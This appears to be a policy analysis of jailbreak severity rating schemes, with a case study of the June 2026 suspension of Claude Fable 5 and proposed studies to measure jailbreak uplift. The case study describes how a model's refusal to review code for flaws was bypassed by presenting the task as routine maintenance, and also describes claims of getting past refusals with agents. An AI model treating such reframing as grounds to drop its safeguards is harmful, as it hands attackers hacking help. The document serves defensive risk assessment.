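This is the main difference from CVSS, in which Log4Shell still scores 10. A CJS-0 rating means that the jailbreak gives attackers no extra help in exploiting Log4Shell, though they can still break into unpatched servers.

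A rating can quickly go out of date. Security companies had scanners for Log4Shell within days of its disclosure, so a jailbreak that deserved a high rating at the start of December 2021 could have deserved CJS-0 before the end of the month. A rating should therefore include its date and a list of the tools in the baseline.

### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework. The framework applies to jailbreaks that have already succeeded against a model's cyber safeguards. According to Kumari, the Forum wants to help organisations decide which jailbreaks to fix first and plans to test the framework on different jailbreaks. The Forum asked for comments by 21 December.

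A rater grades each of four components from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope determine severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery determine likelihood. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the rating. The ceiling keeps a jailbreak that adds little capability from getting a high rating just because it is easy to find and use, and the floor keeps one that adds a great deal from getting a very low rating just because few people can use it yet.

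| | Anthropic's draft CJS scale | Forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker gets | Capability gain, breadth | Capability gain, capability scope |
| How easily they get it | Ease of weaponization, discoverability | Ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Grades | Points on each axis, up to 4 for capability gain | 0 to 3 for each component |
| How the grades combine | Rater adds all four | Rater groups them into severity and likelihood |
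| Role of capability gain | Zero ends the scoring | Sets a floor and a ceiling |
| Baseline | Tools available at the time of rating | Also moves over time |
| Harms covered | Hacking | Hacking |

An invented jailbreak shows how the two schemes work. In January a researcher spends months developing a prompt that makes a hosted model write attack code for several types of flaw in web software, and reports it in confidence. In March somebody posts the prompt online, and in June a free open-weight model starts doing the same work equally well. Suppose raters give the jailbreak 2 for everything that requires judgement:

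| | January: confidential | March: published | June: matched by a free model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CJS capability gain | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| CJS breadth and weaponization | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | Not scored |
| CJS discoverability | 0 | Full marks | Not scored |
| CJS result | Level for 6 points | The same level or higher | CJS-0 |
| Forum: gain and scope | 2 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| Forum: deployment and discovery | 2 and 0 | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |
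| Forum result | Low grade for discovery limits likelihood | Higher likelihood, same severity | Capability gain limits the rating |

In both schemes, publication changes only one of the four grades. The Forum's version is more useful for deciding whether to publish, because a reader can see that the jailbreak has become easier to get but no more powerful. A reader who sees only the CJS level can't tell why it rose. An assessor using either scheme should therefore report all four grades.

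### Adding up the grades

The CJS grades are ordinal, so they show order but not distance. A 2 for capability gain is worse than a 1 but not necessarily twice as bad, and the step from 1 to 2 may be much smaller than the step from 3 to 4. In *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), Jonathan Spring and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University made the same criticism of CVSS, which scores software vulnerabilities, and argued that its designers had never justified doing arithmetic on such grades.

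Two hypothetical jailbreaks can pose different risks but get the same total on the CJS scale. The first gives expert-level help with a single flaw, is awkward to use and remains confidential, so it scores 4 + 0 + 1 + 0 = 5. The second gives slight help with a few simple tasks and is on a public forum, so it scores 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5. Both start at the same severity level, although the first could help an expert break into a bank and the second might save a beginner a few hours of work. The rater can raise the level of the more dangerous one, but the higher rating then comes from the rater's judgement, not the total.

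Adding the scores would rank jailbreaks correctly if each extra point, on any axis, multiplied the risk by the same amount, such as three. This is because the factors in the chain from publication to harm multiply, and adding their logarithms gives the logarithm of their product. Anthropic calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit", but it says this about the final levels, and it has not shown that a point means the same increase on every axis.

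A rating axis with only a few steps probably can't show accurately how much publication increases access to both easy and hard-to-find jailbreaks. Suppose that 1% of would-be attackers would have found a simple technique by themselves, and that 5% have it after publication. That is a fivefold increase, which adds about 1.5 points if each point triples the risk. For a technique that only 0.01% would have found, going to 5% is a 500-fold increase, which adds almost 6 points. An axis with too few steps to fit both increases will understate the effect of publishing the technique that was hard to find.

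An assessor could get around this by using measured quantities where they exist. For example, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* measures the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, and the assessor could report that cost next to the discoverability grade. However, it doesn't apply to a technique that is already public.

### Do high scores predict attacks?

CVSS has been in use long enough for researchers to compare its scores with what attackers did. In *Comparing Vulnerability Severity and Exploits Using Case-Control Studies* (2014), Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci matched exploited flaws with similar unexploited ones. They concluded that fixing a flaw just because it had a high CVSS score was no better than choosing flaws at random. Whether public exploit code existed was a better guide, and whether an exploit was on the black market was better still.

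FIRST's own figures in *The EPSS Model* show CVSS performing slightly better. Of 139,473 published flaws, 3,852 (2.8%) had observed exploitation attempts in October 2023. Among flaws with a CVSS score of 7 or more, the share was 4.0%. Fixing all the flaws in that group would have covered 82% of the flaws that attackers targeted, but it would have meant fixing 57% of all published flaws. FIRST's exploitation forecasts produced a far shorter list, and attackers tried to exploit about 65% of the flaws on it.

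Defenders of CVSS reply that its base score measures how bad a flaw would be if someone exploited it, not whether anyone will. A flaw that could shut down a hospital therefore deserves a high score even if nobody has used it yet. That defence is fair, but it doesn't fully cover the new schemes, because the Forum explicitly grades likelihood and Anthropic wants its scale to reflect "real-world risk". Both need evidence that highly rated jailbreaks lead to more misuse.

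For software vulnerabilities, public exploit code predicted attacks better than severity did, so a jailbreak's discoverability may predict future misuse better than its capability gain does. The best predictor in Allodi and Massacci's study was whether criminals were already selling the exploit. Neither scheme grades this separately, but an assessor can still record it, bearing in mind that some sellers of jailbreaks are frauds.

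### Agreement between raters

A shared scale is of little use if two people rate the same jailbreak differently. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Julia Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 CVSS users and found that they answered some of the system's questions inconsistently, even for common types of flaw. When 59 of them rated the same flaws again later, 68% changed their severity ratings. Most participants knew that CVSS had problems but still found it useful.

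Jailbreak raters may find it even harder to agree, because they must choose a baseline as well as judge the jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) still treated how to set baselines as an open question. About 17 months later, the Forum made capability gain the component that limits all the others.

Small disagreements can also accumulate. If two raters have an 80% chance of agreeing on each of four grades, and the grades are independent, they agree on all four only 41% of the time (0.8^4). The final ratings will match more often than that, because some disagreements cancel out and others are too small to change the level.

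A disagreement about whether capability gain is 0 or 1 matters most. In the June version of the invented jailbreak, one rater might give 0 because a free model does the same work. Another might give 1 because that model needs rented hardware, which a beginner would struggle to set up. On the CJS scale, the first rater stops at CJS-0, while the second adds four points for breadth and weaponization and full marks for discoverability. Their results could be several levels apart, although they disagree by only one point on capability gain. The Forum's ceiling should limit this gap, because a jailbreak with a 1 for capability gain can't rise far on its other grades.

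To test agreement, several raters should score the same set of jailbreaks independently. The share of matching ratings isn't enough by itself, because raters who call almost everything low will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two raters each call 80% of jailbreaks low and 20% high. They would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree on 80%, kappa is 0.12 ÷ 0.32, or about 0.38, which is far less impressive than 80% agreement sounds. The set of jailbreaks they rate should include plenty of borderline cases, since raters will easily agree on a jailbreak that only makes a chatbot swear.

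### Developers rating their own models

A developer has a reason to give a jailbreak of its own model a low severity rating, because a high one could delay a release or alarm customers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticize AI companies for disputing the severity of jailbreaks that outsiders report and deciding for themselves how quickly to fix them. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI also complains that companies have described their safeguards in their own terms and usually compared a model only with its predecessor.

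Under Anthropic's rule against lowering the initial level, a company can't calculate that a jailbreak is CJS-3 and then announce it as CJS-1. But the rule doesn't apply to the grades used in the calculation. Someone who wants a low rating can argue that other models offer the same help and give 0 for capability gain, which ends the scoring. This is also the argument developers are most likely to make about their own products.

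Developers have information that nobody else has, including logs, confidential reports and knowledge of how hard a fix will be. Outsiders have their own incentives too. A researcher may want a high rating for the publicity or the reward, and a company that sells security tests benefits when customers worry. A published scale at least makes disputes more specific. A researcher can point out that the developer scored a jailbreak 0 for capability gain and ask which other model completed the same task, instead of arguing about whether the jailbreak is "serious".

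For that to work, the developer has to publish its four grades, the tools it compared and the date. A second rater with no stake in the model should score the jailbreak without seeing the developer's grades. There is a precedent in software, where the US government's National Vulnerability Database published its own CVSS scores next to vendors' scores for many years. The second rater would need access to the prompt and the harmful output, so a government institute would be a more realistic choice than a volunteer.

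### Harms other than hacking

Both schemes cover only hacking, so neither would rate the chemical-weapon jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to xAI. They don't fully cover fraud either. Anthropic excludes scams and social engineering without malware from the scope of its cyber classifiers, although scams make up much of the misuse that OpenAI has reported.

Starting with hacking makes sense, because security engineers are used to severity scores and raters can test attack code on a computer. Capability gain is much harder to measure in biology, where even the largest trial was too small to rule out important effects. The weights might also have to change, because a jailbreak that supplies the one missing piece of a weapon could be catastrophic and still score low on breadth.

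Another scheme does cover more subjects. Thal (2026), in *JEF Framework Expansion*, lists illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, genetic manipulation and copyright among the harms that 0DIN's Jailbreak Evaluation Framework can score. It measures fidelity, which is how much of the prohibited content a model produces, and combines this with how widely the technique works. The weights in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* give

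score = 10 × (0.25 × share of vendors affected + 0.15 × share of models affected + 0.3 × share of subjects + 0.3 × average fidelity)

In 0DIN's example, a technique affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and has an average fidelity of 80%. It scores 6.95. Unlike the CJS scale and the Forum's framework, this formula gives a higher score to techniques that work on several companies' products, which helps when deciding how many developers to warn.

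But the formula has no baseline, so the score stays the same if a free model begins to give the same answers. It can also rank harms oddly. A technique that reproduces copyrighted text perfectly on every model, but can't be adapted to another subject, scores 10 × (0.25 + 0.15 + 0 + 0.3) = 7.0, slightly more than the technique in the example, even if one of that technique's two subjects is chemical weapons. 0DIN's score therefore measures how far a technique gets past safeguards across the industry, and an assessor would have to estimate the harm separately.

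### The missing number of attackers

Neither Anthropic nor the Forum grades the number of people who want to do the harm, which is the first factor in the chain. The grades they do use match the rest of the chain fairly well. Discoverability corresponds to the share of would-be attackers who obtain the technique, ease of weaponization roughly to the share who get usable output, and capability gain to the added chance of success. Neither grades the size of the harm separately, although Anthropic requires severe consequences for a 4 in capability gain.

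Two jailbreaks can have identical grades and very different effects. Suppose one helps people steal from online shops, which 20,000 people want to do, and the other helps people sabotage water plants, which 20 people want to do. If everything else is equal, the first leads to 1,000 times as many extra attacks. An attack on a water plant might be more than 1,000 times as harmful, but a rater can't tell that from the grades.

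Anthropic's definition of capability gain makes this problem worse because it depends on whether the output is useful to experts "and not only novices". Suppose one jailbreak raises the chance of success by 0.02 for each of 20 experts, which adds 0.4 expected attacks. Another raises it by 0.0002 for each of 5,000 novices, which adds 1.0. The jailbreak for experts would score higher for capability gain but lead to fewer attacks. Anthropic's choice could still be right if experts do more damage per attack, as they probably do, but whether it is right depends on numbers that the scale leaves out.

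The best reason for leaving the number of attackers out of a severity rating is that nobody knows it accurately, and a developer that has just received a report may have to decide within hours whether to act. Raters who had to guess the number would disagree even more than they do now. Leaving it out matters less when a developer is ranking jailbreaks that help with the same crime, because the same people want to commit that crime whichever jailbreak they use.

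The Forum's term "likelihood" could still mislead people. Its two grades for ease measure how easily someone could find and use the jailbreak, not how likely anyone is to try. A published prompt that anyone can paste into a chat window would get the top grade on both, even if it helped with an attack that nobody wanted to carry out. An assessor who needs to estimate risk should give separate ranges for the number of would-be attackers and the size of the harm next to the rating, and say where each range came from.

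## A worked case: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

These rating schemes came out of a dispute over one jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. US officials took about a day to decide how serious the jailbreak was. Much of the evidence they needed became available only later, and some is still unavailable.

### From release to restored access

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. If its classifiers flag a request on a sensitive subject such as hacking or biology, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic says that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, outside firms and its own staff had attacked these safeguards for thousands of hours before the release, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

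Pliny the Liberator claimed to have beaten Fable 5's safeguards almost immediately. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he said he had used several AI agents to get useful information on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, and he posted screenshots. Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said Pliny had only got the model to continue after a refusal, which left the separate classifiers intact. It added that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained general information from public sources.

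Getting a model past its refusals is a jailbreak by the usual definition, so the two sides were partly arguing about what the word means. Their disagreement about which model had answered is more substantial. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that even professional testers couldn't readily tell whether they were getting Fable 5 or a weaker model under the same name. Outsiders can't settle Pliny's claim without the full conversations and an expert's grading of the answers. That claim is separate from the universal technique he announced in July and has withheld.

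On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon told government officials about a different finding. Its researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws after it had refused to look for them. Amazon did not publish the technique. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* adds that a claim by a second researcher, whom it doesn't name, had reportedly alarmed officials too.

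Accounts of the following day differ. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration spent hours early Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a "national security threat", without further details. Both accounts could be true if officials discussed the jailbreak in the morning without saying what threat they thought it posed.

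Anthropic received the Commerce Department's directive at 5:21 p.m., and users had lost access by about 10 p.m. The directive required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreign nationals inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The letter contained little that an assessor could use. According to Anthropic, it gave no specific details of the national security concern. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to all foreign nationals. Commerce also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The essay also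 gives reasons to doubt that answering a user's prompt counts as an export, and a lawsuit filed on 23 June argues that it doesn't.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a select group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts that group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. According to 9to5Mac, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to address security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future releases.

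### How each side explained its actions

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the administration's case on X on 13 June. He wrote that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had broken the guardrails that separate Fable 5 from Mythos's hacking abilities. He said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* (2026) quotes Sacks as saying "Dario refused". Sacks called the request reasonable and said the administration had acted reluctantly. He denied any connection with Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models.

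Sacks also answered Anthropic's argument that the jailbreak was too narrow to matter. He argued that it is hard to call a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon anything but serious, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). His argument is sound if the technique gave access to Mythos's abilities, but whether it did was the main point in dispute.

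Amazon has said little on the record. Its spokesperson said that governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that it is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative. An unnamed source told Politico that the government had asked for Amazon's feedback on the model. ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems* relays a report that Amazon had shared its findings with Anthropic first. Amazon has committed $13 billion to Anthropic, according to IBTimes UK, so it had a lot to lose from a suspension, but it also competes with Anthropic for business customers.

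Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow jailbreak, which essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It argued that withdrawing models over findings like this would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. But it said officials should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

Anthropic also gave Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that she appears to be the only outside expert to have read the report. She denies that the technique is a bypass, arguing that people who defend software need exactly this help every day. Moussouris told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026),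 but she did get the report from a party to the dispute.

Moussouris and dozens of other security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. AI Village, a group that works on AI security, says in *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026) that it helped draft the letter. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models "are not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. According to Moussouris, the other signatories hadn't read Amazon's report, so the letter is evidence about what other models can do, not about what Amazon found.

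### What the technique unblocked

According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when the researchers presented the task as ordinary maintenance. The researchers then turned its output into test scripts through several manual steps. Anthropic acknowledged on 30 June that, in one case, Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw. In its 12 June statement, the company had mentioned only that the technique identified "previously known, minor vulnerabilities".

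The answers were usable in that they identified real flaws in the code. The user had asked for a repair, but that makes little difference because an attacker can learn from a patch where the weakness is. However, nobody could use the planted flaws outside the test, and the known ones endangered only people who hadn't yet installed a fix. The technique could cause new harm only if someone used it on other code.

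Nobody has published a success rate for the technique. Amazon hasn't disclosed how many pieces of code it tried, how many attempts each needed, or how many of the reported flaws were false alarms. An assessor can say only that the technique worked at least several times on the deployed product.

### How new it was and who had it

Presenting a blocked request as legitimate work is one of the oldest types of jailbreak. The GTG-1002 spies had used a version of it the previous autumn. Amazon's jailbreak was of this type, though its wording may have been new for Fable 5. The jailbreak's marginal coverage is unknown because nobody has reported running the older techniques on the same code.

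The jailbreak was also very easy to find. Amazon reported it two days after the release, and a programmer could come across it by accident during normal work. Others were therefore likely to find it independently, and secrecy would not have protected Fable 5 for long.

The number of attackers who used the technique on Fable 5 is unknown, but they had little time, since the model was available for only about three and a half days before the suspension. Anthropic described the technique in general terms on 12 June, as it withdrew the model, and by 15 June Moussouris had published enough detail for others to understand it. By then nobody could try it on Fable 5, and the model returned with a classifier aimed at the technique. The case therefore provides almost no evidence on what happens when someone publishes a working jailbreak for a leading model that stays online.

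### What it gave an attacker

Anthropic gave other models the tasks from Amazon's report. It says Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. For the one exploit demonstration, it tested eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight produced the same result. Anthropic had already said on 12 June that other public models could find the flaws without any bypass.

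If those results are right, the technique provided almost no uplift on these tasks and would be CJS-0 on Anthropic's draft scale. Kimi K2.7 is especially relevant because the US government couldn't withdraw it by writing to an American company.

The fact that weaker models matched the results in Amazon's report doesn't show the most the technique could do. Anthropic hasn't said how many flaws there were. If there were ten and the weaker models found them all, they could still miss up to about 26% of similar flaws, at 95% confidence. The test gives no estimate for harder flaws. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model, so a technique that gave full access to that skill would be far more valuable on difficult code.

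Anthropic says the jailbreak exposed no ability specific to Mythos 5. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) describes the government's claim as being that the jailbreak gave Fable 5 Mythos-level capabilities. A direct test would run the jailbroken Fable 5 on, say, 30 flaws that Mythos 5 can find and Opus 4.8 can't. If it finds none, Anthropic is right. If it finds 25, the government was right to worry. Neither has published a test like this.

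### The suspected Chinese access

The only public suggestion of misuse comes from one unnamed person cited by Albergotti (2026) in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. This person said that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti adds that it was unclear which organisation had done so, how it gained access or how the White House found out.

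The claim changed as other outlets repeated it. Nolan wrote that the group was suspected of using the jailbreak Amazon discovered, but Albergotti's article, as updated on 13 June, doesn't connect the group with Amazon's technique. The difference matters because a group that had already got into Mythos, which had lighter safeguards, would have had little need for a jailbreak of Fable 5.

Anthropic disputed the claim's role in the decision. Its spokesperson said the White House hadn't raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak, and that the company bars use of its products from within China. Neither statement rules out unauthorised access, and Tom's Hardware notes that outsiders had already reached Mythos in April using information from a data breach. The claim is unconfirmed and covers only AI use, one of the four links needed to trace a harm to a jailbreak. No public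 source shows that anyone used Amazon's technique to attack a real system.

### The new classifier and its cost

Anthropic trained its new classifier during the suspension and says the classifier blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. It says the model may give information in the remaining cases that is too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic hasn't published how many attempts the 99% figure is based on.

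When Fable 5's new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says can find the same flaws. Unless Opus 4.8 refuses, the attacker gets equivalent help from the weaker model. So if Anthropic is right, the classifier prevents hardly any harm on tasks like Amazon's. It adds real protection only if the technique could have reached abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks, which the government believed and Anthropic denied.

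Either way, legitimate users face more false alarms in routine coding, which Anthropic admits without giving a rate. Tech Jacks Solutions cites early Anthropic data in which Fable 5 fell back to the weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate varied widely even before the new classifier. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* shows a fallback rate of 100% on one programming test, ProgramBench.

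Suppose, for illustration, that programmers run a million sessions a day, the new classifier interrupts an extra 1% of them, and ten attackers a day try the technique. The classifier would then interrupt 10,000 innocent sessions a day to stop ten attackers, or 1,000 for each one. That could be worth it if each attacker would otherwise have had Mythos-level help, but hardly worth it if they can all find the same flaws with Opus 4.8. Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the organisations most in need of help lose the most, because few of them will ever qualify for Mythos.

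Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of their view, and it covers the safeguards as a whole, so it doesn't confirm the 99% figure. If the summary is accurate, experts in the department that ordered the suspension thought highly even of the safeguards that Amazon had bypassed.

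### Which findings others have confirmed

| Finding | Who reports it | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 found flaws after first refusing to look for them | Amazon's unpublished report | Good: Anthropic reviewed the evidence and Moussouris read the report |
| Weaker models find the same flaws | Anthropic | Partial: Moussouris and the open letter agree, but nobody has published a repeat of the test |
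| The technique exposed no Mythos-level ability | Anthropic | Partial: Moussouris saw only routine defensive work in the report, but no test on harder code is public |
| The new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | None public |
| The new classifier causes more false alarms | Anthropic | Moussouris agrees, but nobody has published a rate |
| A China-linked group accessed Mythos | One unnamed source | None |
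| Pliny got dangerous answers from Fable 5 | Pliny | None, and Anthropic denies it |

The first row is the most secure because people on opposite sides accept it. Anthropic's admission about false alarms is also fairly credible because it counts against its own product. The findings on uplift matter most for the risk, but the public has to rely for them largely on Anthropic, which wanted its model back on sale.

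### What officials did not know on 12 June

Officials had evidence that the technique worked and Anthropic's assurance that it didn't matter. They could have checked part of that assurance the same day by giving the same code to GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5 had found the same flaws, that would have been a strong reason not to suspend Fable 5 over the ones in Amazon's report, because attackers could have kept finding them with GPT-5.5. An unnamed official told Axios that the administration didn't regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. That reasoning applies to the jailbreak only if it gave users capabilities at Mythos's level.

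The most important missing fact was therefore how far the technique could go on harder code, which could have changed the decision in either direction. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a three-day pause would cost users $30 million, and that leaving Fable 5 online during that time would do $1 billion of damage if the technique unlocked Mythos-level hacking and none if it didn't. Pausing is then the better choice if the chance of the technique unlocking that level of hacking is above 3%. An official who put the chance at 10% on Friday should have paused the model, then restored it on Monday if weekend tests cut the chance to 1%. Under these assumptions, a short pause for testing is easy to defend, but justifying an 18-day suspension requires evidence that the tests went badly, and the government has published none.

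Officials also didn't know how soon Anthropic could fix the problem. According to Sacks, they wanted a fix or a withdrawal, and an unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to do either. A credible offer of a fix would probably have changed the decision. Anthropic had its new classifier ready within 18 days, but there is no public information on whether it could have deployed a cruder one within hours. A crude filter would have sent many harmless programming requests to Opus 4.8, but that would have been a smaller loss than having no Fable 5.

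Evidence of actual attacks would have made the case for suspension much stronger. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days, so it could search every conversation since the release. It told SecurityWeek that a review of recent usage had found nobody getting genuinely dangerous content past the safeguards, but it was responding to Pliny's claim. A similar search for Amazon's technique would have been difficult because an attacker's request would look much like a programmer's, so finding nothing after three days should have had little effect on anyone's view of the suspension.

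If it had been confirmed that a China-linked group had got into Mythos, officials would have needed to find out whose access the group was using and cut it off. A better classifier on Fable 5 would not have blocked that access.

Finally, the government had not said how much jailbreak risk it would accept. AInauten's *The White House Wants Anthropic to Block All Jailbreaks* summarises a WIRED report that the administration wanted Fable 5 kept offline unless Anthropic could show that nobody could bypass its guardrails. The same report claims that the National Security Agency had found ways to disable some of the safeguards, but no evidence for this is public. Anthropic says no developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so under that standard the missing facts about Amazon's technique would not have changed the decision. The government lifted the controls on 30 June without any such proof,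 so by then it had accepted a lower standard, which it hasn't specified.

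## Studies that could settle the disagreement

Anthropic and the US government disagreed about what Amazon's technique could do on harder code, which a weekend of tests might have settled. They apparently also disagreed about how much jailbreak risk is acceptable, and those tests could not have settled that.

The wider argument about published jailbreaks likewise involves both facts and values. People disagree about how many would-be attackers use a published technique and how much they gain from it, which are factual questions even if they are hard to answer. They also disagree about how much weight a small chance of mass harm deserves, which is a value judgment.

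Suppose two people agree that publishing a certain jailbreak will save two lives by forcing a faster fix, and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected loss from an attack is one life, so someone who counts all expected deaths equally will publish, but someone who gives deaths in a mass attack three times the weight will not. They agree on every number, so more data won't settle their disagreement.

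A law can set a threshold without changing anyone's values. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft federal bill that Anthropic has shared with members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. This threshold specifies how large the harm must be, but not how likely.

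People can also disagree about how much evidence to demand before acting. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. It is useful to ask each side, before anyone collects data, which result would change its mind, because a study probably won't help if someone can't name one.

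### Predictions to record in advance

The thresholds below are only illustrations, and the two sides would have to negotiate real ones.

| Disputed fact | Study | Prediction if publication adds little | Prediction if it adds a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do more attackers try the technique after publication? | Audit of company logs | Accounts attempting serious misuse rise by less than 10% | They at least double |
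| Does the jailbreak help them complete a task? | Randomized trial | Completion rises by less than 1 percentage point | It rises by at least 5 points |
| Does publication save attackers much work? | Test teams with and without the technique | Teams with it succeed at most 1.2 times as fast | They succeed at least twice as fast |
| How many published jailbreaks lead to serious misuse? | Register of all published jailbreaks | Fewer than 1 in 150 within a year | More than 1 in 20 |

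Either side should change its mind if the whole 95% confidence interval falls outside the range that side predicted. If the interval covers both predicted ranges, the study was too small to settle the disagreement, and neither side can cite it as support.

### Auditing logs before and after publication

An auditor can compare a company's logs from the month before a publication with those from the month after. Misuse may change over the same period for other reasons, such as growth in the number of users, so the auditor also needs a comparison model on which testers have confirmed that the technique fails:

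effect = (after − before, on the affected model) − (after − before, on the comparison model)

Suppose each model has 100 million accounts. On the affected model, reviewers find 1,000 accounts attempting serious misuse before publication and 1,600 after it. On the comparison model, they find 1,000 before and 1,200 after. The auditor would therefore have expected 1,200 accounts on the affected model without publication, and would attribute about 400 more to publication, with a 95% interval of roughly 260 to 540. Because that is an increase of a third, both predictions in the table would be wrong.

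The auditor has to search all the accounts, because a random sample of a million from each model would give expected counts of 10, 16, 10 and 12 and an interval from about −10 to 18.

The comparison can still mislead if attackers leave the comparison model for the newly broken one, because the formula counts them twice, once as a rise on the broken model and once as a fall on the comparison model. The auditor should check whether misuse on the comparison model drops below its earlier trend. Developers also tend to build a detector for a technique once it is public, which makes misuse appear to rise, so the auditor must run the same detector on the earlier logs. With Fable 5's 30-day retention period, those logs may no longer exist, so a researcher would have to warn the auditor before publishing.

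Current logs also miss many successful jailbreaks. To estimate how many, the auditor could have testers plant known cases among the accounts and count how many the company's search finds. If it finds 45 of 50, its estimated detection rate is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%. The planted cases should include techniques that get past the classifiers, or the estimate will be too high.

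### A trial with four groups

Logs show who tried a jailbreak but seldom what they gained. That takes a trial, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends describing one by its AI system, its outcome, the people it covers and the alternative they are compared with, because researchers use "uplift" for helpful and harmful effects alike. Existing uplift trials mostly compare people who have AI with people who don't. For a jailbreak, researchers would randomly assign participants to one of four groups:

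- a search engine alone
- the model with its safeguards
- the same model with the jailbreak
- the same model with its safeguards switched off

The uplift from the jailbreak is the jailbroken group's completion rate minus the safeguarded group's. The gap between the jailbroken group and the group without safeguards shows how much an attacker still loses to problems such as failed prompts or less accurate answers. If the safeguarded group does as well as the group without safeguards, the safeguards aren't preventing anything on that task, so a jailbreak would add little. The three groups with AI should also have access to the best open-weight model, because real attackers would.

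The number of people needed depends on the smallest difference the researchers want to detect. Suppose 5% of the safeguarded group would complete the task and 10% of the jailbroken group. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when none exists (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). The standard formula is

people per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

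where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. With p₁ = 0.05 and p₂ = 0.10, this gives

7.85 × (0.0475 + 0.09) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 430

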